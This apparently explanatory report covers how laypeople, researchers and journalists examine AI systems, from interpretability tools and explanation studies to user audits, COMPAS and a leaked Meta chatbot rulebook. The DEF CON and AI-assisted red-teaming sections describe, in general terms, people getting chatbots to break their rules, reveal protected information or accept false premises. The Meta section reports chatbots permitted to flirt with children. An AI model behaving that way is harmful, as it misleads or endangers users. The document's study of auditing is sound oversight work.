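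Neuronpedia, a free website, lets anyone browse such features without writing code. Visitors can enter a sentence, see which features it activates and read the passages behind each label. For some models, they can turn a feature up or down and compare the replies. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, released a related tool called Monitor in 2024. In one demonstration, Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor showed activity in neurons (the network's individual calculating units) that Transluce had linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model answered correctly.

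A non-specialist could follow that experiment and repeat it. She could also be misled by a feature's label, which is a guess based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. The feature may respond more weakly to something else, and it can be active without affecting the answer. Switching the feature off is a much better test of whether it affects the answer than reading its label, although one successful test does not show that the feature explains similar mistakes elsewhere.

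For public oversight, access is the bigger limitation. These tools need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on models whose developers have published the weights. Most of the best-known chatbots do not run on such models. A benefits adviser could look up the agency's model on Neuronpedia only if the contractor had chosen one that the site covers. Even then, she would not see the contractor's instructions or the agency's folder of guidance.

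### What people want to know

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. In one, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the system be explainable in non-technical terms, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only made a recommendation. Samples representative of the United States and Britain gave average ratings of about 3.7.

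In further studies, participants thought explanations mattered more for uses such as allocating vaccines when the stakes were high and when supplies were scarce. But if an explainable system would be less accurate, they put accuracy first in the same cases where they had most wanted explanations. Members of citizens' juries have faced a similar choice after longer discussion.

These findings don't show that the public can do without explanations where the stakes are high, because the participants were comparing descriptions that stated how accurate each system was. The woman who was refused a loan doesn't have that information, and an explanation is one of her few ways to discover that the bank has her debt wrong. Nussberger and colleagues also note that explainable systems are only sometimes less accurate.

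People differ in what they want an explanation to cover. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people recruited at a job agency and in an apartment complex of mostly retirees. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for elderly people in care. In two 15-minute sessions, they could ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered in conversation. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know what the institution intended by using the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. A worried jobseeker could not learn from SHAP or a counterfactual why the job agency wants to predict her chances at all.

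After receiving answers, participants felt more confident about their decisions, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood. Some tried to rely on someone else's understanding instead. That can be sensible, since most people rely on a doctor to understand their blood test, but it only works if they have a suitable person to turn to.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

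Several experiments have found that explanations make people view an AI system more favourably. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants viewed charts of how an AI had reached its decisions, with and without text written by a language model. They rated both their trust and their understanding higher with the text, and feeling that they understood more accounted for at least some of the increase in trust. Neither rating measured whether they could recognise a bad decision. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that users often treated an "understandable" decision as a "fair" one. A decision can be understandable and still unfair, as when a bank clearly explains an unfair rule.

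Tests of actual understanding have produced mixed results. Schmude and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bertrand and colleagues in which SHAP explanations of a financial adviser program's recommendations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust it to the right degree. Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations helped laypeople understand a system for student admissions, but Bove and colleagues found the opposite with interactive explanations for car insurance. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, lay users preferred pictures to text but had difficulty reading the pictures correctly.

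The form of a counterfactual also matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, scores for the importance of each factor, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and trust in it, compared with no explanation. In the loan example, a range might be "any debt up to $3,000", which gives the applicant a better idea of the cutoff than a single figure would.

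The most useful experiments include wrong answers from the AI, because a good explanation should make people more willing to follow correct advice and less willing to follow mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. The share who switched when the AI disagreed with them was as follows:

| Participants and explanation | AI was right | AI was wrong |
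|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so they barely helped these participants tell good suggestions from bad ones. Participants with a little experience of AI did better with text, but with bar charts they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones. These results compare subgroups in one experiment, and another task might well produce different figures, but they still give a strong reason not to count persuasion as understanding.

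Readers may be swayed by how an explanation sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often judge an explanation by how plausible it seems instead of whether it is correct, and that wordiness can increase their trust. This is especially worrying with language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a possible remedy. It measured "false trust", the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. When participants saw only the AI's solution, they judged 57.3 per cent of answers correct, and 47.3 per cent of those were wrong. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the experimenters included, so the differences between conditions are more informative. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only reasons in favour of the answer,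 and lowest when it gave reasons for and against it. A bank could try something similar by including in its letter the strongest reasons for approving the loan.

### Pamuk's alternative

Even a borrower who understands the letter explaining a lender's decision may be unable to challenge the rule behind it. Pamuk, writing about government decisions, argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency are both supposed to empower citizens but leave them dependent on others.

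A counterfactual gives a person more power to get what she wants, but also gives the state more power over her. Child protection agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines an algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents could not examine the advice or ask why it should work, and with so much at stake they could hardly ignore it. If they complied, they would make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform.

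Pamuk uses "transparency" to mean disclosing technical details of a model and using tools such as LIME and SHAP to show which factors influenced its outputs. This gives the public more information than most people can follow and too little explanation to interpret it. Somebody has to select and explain the material. Officials often do not understand the systems either, so the work goes to outside experts, often from the company that built the system, who gain influence over both the government and the public. Pamuk does not oppose transparency, but she thinks it needs to be combined with other checks on those experts.

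She proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would have to defend the whole system in public, including what they designed it to achieve, how well its developers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses. For the benefits chatbot, the agency would explain whether it preferred to risk discouraging eligible people or encouraging ineligible ones, and why. It would also report how many of each the chatbot had misled. Citizens could then judge the answer by their own political standards, as they would judge a change to the benefit itself.

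Pamuk's clearest example comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. Pamuk acknowledges that it was not a machine learning system. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Such a student could have learned from a counterfactual explanation only that she needed better marks or a higher rank in her school. The government instead explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to past years, and the public could connect those aims to the results. People protested, and both the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned, although by Pamuk's account the algorithm had broken no law.

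Pamuk's American cases show what happens without a public defence. In March 2025, the State Department announced that it would use AI to find foreign students whose social media appeared to support terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn which phrases she should have deleted, and others would learn to censor themselves. A list of factors might show that verses from the Quran weighed heavily, but not whether officials had a defensible reason for that. Pamuk would ask how officials defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used for training, and how many wrongly revoked visas they would accept.

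Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about the tool that helps its staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county published much of the data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk argues that county officials never publicly defended their choices to the families most affected.

The A-level case supports Pamuk's proposal less than it seems to, because students could see their own grades and compare them with their teachers' predictions. Many would have protested whatever the government said. People who never learn that a system misjudged them would not know to object. Pamuk accepts that a justification achieves little without an engaged public and effective ways to penalise officials.

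A system-level justification also would not tell the woman who was refused a loan what to do about her debt, so she would still need a counterfactual. Citizens cannot check an agency's error figures by reading its statement, so someone with access to the logs has to check them.

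## What do ordinary users find when they test AI systems?

Users of an AI system often run into its errors before anyone has counted them. Users usually far outnumber testers, so they are more likely to encounter a rare fault. But the system's maker and operator learn about the fault only if someone recognises and reports it.

Suppose that the benefits chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 100,000 uses, and that experts ask it 1,000 questions before the launch. Each question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the fault, so the experts have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would need to ask roughly 300,000 questions.

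In a million ordinary uses, the fault appears about ten times. But many people will not notice the error, and many who do will not report it to the agency. If people report only one occurrence in 1,000, the agency again has about a 1 per cent chance of receiving any report.

| Uses | Expected occurrences | Share reported | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert tests | 0.01 | All | 1% |
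| 1 million ordinary uses | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 million ordinary uses | 10 | 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 million ordinary uses | 10 | All | More than 99.9% |

These figures assume that the experts' questions are a random sample of what people ask. A tester who knows which questions are likely to cause trouble has a much better chance of finding a fault. Suppose one user in 2,000 describes irregular weekly pay and the chatbot misleads one in 50 of them, so the overall rate is still one wrong answer in 100,000 uses. A benefits adviser who tries 50 different questions about irregular weekly pay has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Laypeople can therefore improve on the experts' 1 per cent by reporting more of the wrong answers they come across or by knowing which questions to try.

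### Everyday auditing on Twitter

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 cases in which people came across harmful behaviour while using a system normally and then looked into it. Typically, somebody notices an odd result and tells others, people suggest explanations and test them, and in some cases somebody changes the system. Many such audits stop early. One that went through every stage concerned the software that cropped pictures on Twitter, now called X.

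Twitter had used a machine learning model to crop pictures since 2018. Its developers trained the model on recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at pictures. For each part of a new picture, the model estimated how likely someone was to look there first, a quality called saliency. The software then cropped the picture around the point with the highest estimated saliency.

In September 2020, researcher Colin Madland posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise the face of a Black colleague. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him. Shen and colleagues suggest that he may have noticed sooner because he was already writing about a similar problem in other software.

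Another user placed photographs of Senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the model's choice, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. People varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained that the software did not use facial recognition. With black-box access, the users ruled out a few explanations but did not find the cause.

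Most people who take part in such an audit do very little. In three cases summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, each user typically contributed a single tweet. The tweets mainly helped by making the problem hard to ignore, and the company or a public authority then audited the system.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping model before launching it. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes how staff placed two faces in one picture, in random order, and checked whether the model favored either one. The pairs compared white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female faces. The company conceded that it should have published the method so that outsiders could repeat the test.

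### What Twitter's second test found

A few striking pictures cannot show whether a model favours one group in general. Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, tested for this in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), using photographs of celebrities labelled as Black or white and as women or men. For each pair of these four groups, they drew a random picture from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which person the model chose, repeating this 10,000 times.

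The users were right that Twitter's image-cropping model favoured white people, although the imbalance was far smaller than the viral examples suggested. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model departed from an even split by 4 percentage points, choosing the white person in about 54 of every 100 pairs. The gap was 7 points among women and 2 among men. Some users had also complained that the model preferred men, but the test showed an 8-point gap in favour of women.

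Small tests by users could easily have missed a gap of this size. One Twitter user ran 92 trials with faces from a research collection, and the model chose the Black person more often. With 92 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by 10 percentage points in either direction. A tester needs about 600 pairs of faces to reduce that margin to 4 points. Having 600 people post the same picture of McConnell and Obama would not have helped, because the software always cropped a given picture the same way.

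The result of the 92 trials may also have been accurate for the pictures used. Yee and colleagues note that those faces had a plain white background, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. They speculate that the model may have responded to contrast, since lighter skin stands out against a dark background and darker skin against a white one. In another version of their test, they scored each picture separately and then compared the scores, and the preference for white men over Black men reversed. A layperson could reasonably have reached either conclusion about race, depending on the pictures she chose.

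Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. The researchers checked 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and found that the crop missed the head in no more than three of each. In those cases, it usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. They called this analysis preliminary. The samples were also small for finding a rare fault, since one that affects 1 picture in 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 100 pictures.

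Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and then gave them to everyone on its phone apps, at least for photographs of standard proportions. It concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". To address the measured bias, Twitter could instead have tried to adjust the model until it treated the groups equally. But users had also objected that they had no say in how their pictures appeared, and equal treatment would not have answered that objection. The case is good evidence that users' complaints can lead to a change, but weaker evidence that users can measure a bias, which took researchers 10,000 trials per comparison.

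### Publicity and proof

In the four cases that Shen and colleagues studied in depth, the attention users attracted had little to do with how well they had established the fault.

| Case | What users suspected | What the evidence showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, race | Previews favoured white people | A modest imbalance, in Twitter's later test | Wide press coverage; Twitter cut back automatic cropping |
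| Twitter, gender | Previews cut off women's heads | No such pattern in Twitter's small later test | Little discussion when a user first raised it in 2019 |
| Yelp | The site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising | Never proved | Almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful |
| Booking.com | Hotel scores were too high | Guests who chose the worst option throughout still gave 2.5 out of 10 | Little publicity; the site later lowered the minimum to 1 |

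Business owners on Yelp had their income at stake and could compare experiences on the site's forums. Booking.com gave its guests no way to talk to one another, so they reported the problem in their hotel reviews. Each guest could test the fault alone by entering the lowest marks and reading the total. The Yelp business owners had a much harder task, because they needed to compare many businesses that bought advertising with similar ones that did not, and they couldn't see how the site chose which reviews to hide.

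Sometimes one example is enough to show that a system has done something wrong. Google Photos labelled a man's Black friends as "gorillas", which was unacceptable however often it happened. Showing a pattern takes more testing. Latanya Sweeney, a professor, found an advertisement suggesting an arrest record beside her own name, but she had to search for many names before she could say that the advertisements followed a racial pattern.

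Users sometimes find problems that a company's own testers missed. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in software that wrote captions for pictures. After the launch, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A tester who attended a mosque would probably have thought to test a picture of one.

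The 15 cases do not show how often everyday auditing works, because the researchers began with well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, a method that would miss complaints nobody noticed. Several of the people who started these audits were also experts, including Sweeney and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher whose face an analysis program had failed to detect. Both used formal methods to follow up what they had noticed as users. Corrections also may not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with its translation software assigning stereotypical genders to professions, but users found the same problem in other languages in 2021.

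### The 2021 bias bounty

Companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. Twitter adapted this practice to bias by releasing the code for its cropping model and holding a competition in which anyone could look for harms. The competition opened on 30 July and awarded $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Entrants had much more access than the people who had posted test pictures the year before.

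Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner altered pictures of faces and found that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and the third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another entrant found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. The findings on age, body shape and script went beyond the published analysis by Yee and colleagues, which had examined race and gender.

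Several entrants in Twitter's competition reported similar problems. This overlap is wasteful if a company pays for each report, but it makes the findings more credible because the entrants worked separately. Twitter said that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, but it did not say how many, so the competition does not show how well laypeople do compared with specialists, even when both have the code.

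Twitter's bug bounty also came too late to affect the decision to withdraw the cropping model, which the company had started doing months earlier. Twitter planned to use its scoring guide for the entries in later internal risk assessments, and hoped that other developers who used similar eye-tracking data would learn from the results. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril found the exercise interesting but thought it mainly revealed how powerless regulators were. Twitter had chosen the system, the rules and the prizes, and no regulator had required any of this.

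### What people find when researchers ask them to look

Researchers can raise the reporting rate by asking for reports. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) first watched 23 people search Google Images for harmful results, then asked them to keep a diary for 14 days. Participants could search deliberately or note whatever they came across while using any system. They submitted 160 reports, each with evidence, on topics including age, disability, religion and body type as well as race and gender.

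The researchers paid $5 for each report, up to $30 per person, and at least 22 of the 160 reports came from people who had already earned the maximum. This suggests some participants wanted to report what they saw, though the fee presumably helped them get started.

Participants' personal experience of prejudice strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. This supports the knowledge argument, but it also means the choice of participants affects which faults come to light, and nobody who volunteered for this study described themselves as "very conservative". Later group discussions helped participants make sense of some of the diary reports. The figure of 160 is a count of possible harms as users saw them, not of confirmed faults or faults that the companies did not know about.

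### IndieLabel

An individual complaint is easy to dismiss as one person's bad luck. To show a pattern in a system that rates online comments, a user might have to read and rate thousands of them. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work to about 20 ratings.

They tested it on Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers including *The New York Times* and *El País* have used it to flag comments for human review or reject them automatically. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains that the user first rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra examples near the line between acceptable and toxic, where people are most likely to disagree.

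After a user rates some comments, IndieLabel predicts how she would rate the rest of the dataset. It can do this because the comment-scoring system's training data include individual people's ratings as well as the averages. The method, collaborative filtering, is also used to recommend films. If a viewer likes the same 20 films as certain other people, the software predicts that she will like other films they enjoyed. Similarly, if an IndieLabel user gives low toxicity ratings to comments in which gay people apply an old insult to themselves, the software gives more weight to raters who did the same when it estimates her ratings for comments she hasn't seen. Training the personal model takes about 30 seconds.

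IndieLabel measures an AI system against the user's own judgment, whereas most tests treat the system as the standard and look for people who disagree with it. The user chooses a topic or types in a few words, and a chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the scores she is predicted to give. She reads the comments behind the differences, picks out examples and writes a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

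In a study by Lam and colleagues, seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective. They found problems that earlier expert audits had also found, which is some evidence that the method works. They also found that Perspective was too lenient towards veiled hatred and too strict towards slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. Stanford HAI describes some of the findings as issues that nobody had flagged before, but Lam and colleagues say only that these problems were "previously underreported".

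A user's disagreement with Perspective does not always reveal a fault, because users also disagree with each other. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted to exclude it altogether. A developer can learn from IndieLabel how far users disagree, but still has to choose a rule. IndieLabel's predictions are probably least reliable for people whose views few of the original raters shared, and these are often the people whose experience a user audit needs most. A user can correct the predictions by rating more comments, but only if she notices that they are wrong.

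Stanford HAI does not report that Perspective's developers changed anything in response. In a later article, *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version that sends users' reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities, so users no longer need a researcher to pass them on. Adapting the method to another system requires a suitable dataset, which an outside group would have to obtain itself if the company refused to help. The method works better for systems that give scores than for chatbots, whose replies have no single number to compare.

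### WeAudit

Deng and colleagues (2025) developed WeAudit, which guides people through an audit of software that generates images from text. The team first asked users and AI practitioners what they needed. Then 45 users tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with WeAudit over three weeks, and the researchers interviewed ten practitioners about the results.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes WeAudit as two connected loops. In the first, users explore what to ask for and inspect the resulting pictures. In the second, they reflect on possible harms, write reports, discuss them and check one another's findings. Users can see worked examples and what other people have tried. This addresses a weakness of the Twitter audit, where nobody had a good way to keep track of thousands of posts.

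WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others might have overlooked, and practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. This is encouraging, but several of Park's co-authors had also worked on WeAudit, and practitioners can call a report useful without having to act on it. A better measure would be how many reports described a fault that the developer's own tests had missed, and how many of those faults were gone six months later. The three-week trial also tested the whole system together, so it cannot separate the effect of the discussions from that of the examples or the reporting form.

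### The Glasgow audits

People can examine an AI system before it is in general use. In a project led from Glasgow, 17 people without AI expertise considered two systems. SPARRA helps Scotland's health service predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The School Attachment Monitor, a prototype, analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand their bonds with their caregivers. The participants included patient representatives, teachers and parents, so some might use the systems and others might be the subject of decisions made with them.

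The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that ordinary users readily identified possible harms, sometimes including ones the developers did not seem to have considered. They found it daunting to decide how to measure those harms, but did better when the researchers gave them step-by-step prompts and examples of measures from elsewhere.

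For example, a patient representative might worry that people who rarely see a doctor look healthier in the records than they are. To test this, somebody has to define "rarely", find patients who meet that definition and whom the system rated as low-risk, and compare the share who ended up in hospital with the share among similar patients who see a doctor often. Then somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The representative knows why the question matters and can fairly claim a say in that decision, but she needs a statistician for the earlier steps.

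Participants also disliked having to mark each part of a system as a pass or a fail, and asked for a third option when a result fit neither. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms. This makes sense for SPARRA, since a prediction that somebody may soon need hospital treatment could lead to earlier help.

The project shows that laypeople can raise good questions about a system that makes predictions, but not that the harms they described were occurring. The university's account does not give the number of concerns that were new to the developers or mention any change to either system.

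### Mass red-teaming at DEF CON

Organisers can also bring thousands of people together and ask them to make a system fail. The largest early event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held 17,469 conversations with eight language models. Participants were given challenges, such as getting a model to state something false or reveal information it was supposed to protect. Park and colleagues describe a mixture of hackers, students and researchers, so the participants were not a sample of ordinary users, even though the event was public.

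The participants showed that people could get the models to break their developers' rules and, for example, give instructions for illicit activities. Because they were trying to cause such replies, their results do not show how often an ordinary person would receive one. Despite its size, the event was also unlikely to reveal rare accidental failures. If all the conversations had been ordinary ones with a single model, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have had a 16 per cent chance of appearing. If the conversations had been divided equally among eight models, each model would have had about 2,200, and the chance of the failure appearing in any one model would have been 2 per cent.

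A large count of successful attacks is also hard for developers to use, because hundreds of conversations may exploit the same weakness and one strange reply may never recur. Specialists at the companies already knew that people could persuade language models to break their rules. It was more useful for them to learn which failures were new, and the total number of conversations does not show that.

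The organisers changed the design in 2024. Participants examined a single open model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and submitted flaw reports. A flaw report is a structured account of a fault in an AI system, sent to those who can correct it. Representatives of the model's safety programme judged whether each report revealed a gap in the published description of OLMo's purpose, capabilities and hazards. If it did, they could change the documentation and pay the participant a bounty.

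This exercise was smaller, with 495 participants, but its findings went to someone with the authority to act on them. Participants could also judge the model against its documentation, and arguing that a reply contradicted the documentation is more precise than saying that it was bad. Correcting the documentation is still a limited remedy, because it may inform future users of a weakness without removing it from the model.

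### Testing with an AI assistant

If human testers cannot try enough questions, AI can suggest more. Park and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 71 students on a course at an American university, most of whom had no experience of red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a chatbot that recommended products, and another 12 minutes looking with AI help. About half started with the AI help, so that practice would not favour either method.

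One assistant suggested questions, such as ones that assumed a false claim about a product was true. Another read the finished conversation and pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The students could accept, change or ignore anything the assistants produced.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
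| Different strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled with help, but only 30 students did better, while six did worse. The other 35 found nothing with or without it, which suggests that not everyone can sit down and break a chatbot. But twelve minutes is very little time, and a person who relied on such a chatbot for weeks would have many more chances to notice its failures.

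The larger problem is that the students decided whether their own attempts had succeeded. When they had AI help, they decided after an assistant had told them what might be wrong. The higher rate could therefore reflect better questions, a greater readiness to call a reply a failure, or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the same conversations without knowing which method each student used.

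The students seem to have relied heavily on the assistants. The second assistant flagged failures in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students chose the same category of failure for 96 per cent of those and the same severity for 81 per cent. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student felt closer to the reports written without help, and admitted that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But the students seem to have accepted the second assistant's labels far more readily than its judgement of whether an attempt had exposed a failure, since they counted only 51 attempts as successful.

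Suggested questions had a more mixed effect. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had otherwise. Even the questions students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4 per cent in the other, so some may have learned from the examples. But six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one noticed her own questions had begun to follow the same style.

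AI help also led each student to search more widely, but as a group the 71 students tried every strategy and reported every type of failure on the researchers' list with or without it. Assistance would save effort for a small team, but the results give less reason to expect it to help a large, varied crowd find new kinds of failure. The study did not test whether any of the failures were new to experts, and the researchers had set up the shopping chatbot for the experiment, so there was no commercial product to fix.

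They also showed the reports to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to repeat conversations that had exposed a fault, to check that a fix had worked. They also wanted to know what the testers had tried without success, since ten faults in 20 attempts mean something different from ten in 2,000, and they wanted to evaluate the assistants as well as the chatbot. One worried that AI-generated questions "converge upon averages". The assistants and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 family of models, so they may have shared some blind spots. For example, an assistant whose questions all presume a steady monthly wage could generate 300,000 questions about housing benefit without including the cleaner's.

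## How do journalists investigate AI systems?

The students who tested the shopping chatbot could see only its replies. Reporters can often learn more because they can spend months on one system, use freedom of information laws and protect sources who leak documents. They use four main methods: they obtain documents, rebuild a system from its data or code, put many questions to a public system, and collect records of what a system showed real users.

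### Records requests and leaks

A records request works best when the reporter knows what to ask for. She might learn from a contract or council minutes that an agency uses a system to score people, then request the manual, the list of factors, any evaluations and the emails about whether to adopt the system. If the agency refuses, she can appeal. Once she has the records, she has to check them with the people who built or used the system.

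Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated a scorecard that Dutch municipalities had used to estimate which benefit claimants might commit fraud. Its *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes four months of requests for documents. National use of the scorecard had ended in 2020, but the documents showed that some municipalities still had other software with the same scoring built in. Internal emails showed what officials thought about the ethics and legality of the scoring. Two Dutch media partners tracked down the original developers to confirm that the calculations matched.

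Freedom of information laws generally do not cover private companies, so reporters who investigate these companies often depend on leaks. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator then opened an investigation.

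A document showed that Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. Testing could not have established this, because someone who saw a chatbot do so could have taken it for a malfunction. But the rules do not show how often chatbots behaved that way.

### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known investigation of a scoring system is the non-profit newsroom ProPublica's study of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters requested records and checked whether the software's predictions came true. COMPAS uses 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Its maker, Northpointe, did not publish the calculations. Julia Angwin, one of the reporters, later recalled in The Markup that the work took two years.

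ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, opens with two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS rated her at high risk of reoffending, with a score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

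To test for a pattern, the reporters assembled a much larger set of cases. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the steps:

1. The county sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom it had assessed before trial.
2. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75 per cent.
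3. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations.
4. They counted scores of 5 to 10, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as "higher risk", and compared the scores with what happened to 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
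| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 805 higher risk. This false positive rate was almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica also calculated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and gender with similar criminal histories and later offending.

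The same table includes 349 white defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk and 532 Black defendants whom it wrongly rated low risk. The reporters could have found a pair among those cases that suggested the opposite bias. The evidence of bias is in the error rates, and the cases of Borden and Prater only illustrate it.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. By that standard COMPAS did reasonably well, since 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants it rated higher risk were rearrested. The company also accused ProPublica of ignoring the base rate (the share of each group that reoffends) and of inflating the errors by counting medium scores as higher risk.

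In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that their 45 per cent figure already took reoffending into account. They had grouped medium with high scores because Northpointe had told agencies in its user guide to pay more attention to both. When they counted only high scores, the gap widened, with false positive rates of 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones.

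Neither reply settled the main disagreement. ProPublica wanted people who would not reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly labeled whatever their race, while Northpointe wanted a label to be equally reliable for every race. Both demands sound reasonable, and a designer might hope to meet both.

### Why both sides could not have what they wanted

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this is impossible for an imperfect tool when base rates differ. The proof uses one equation, which holds for any group of people:

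FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

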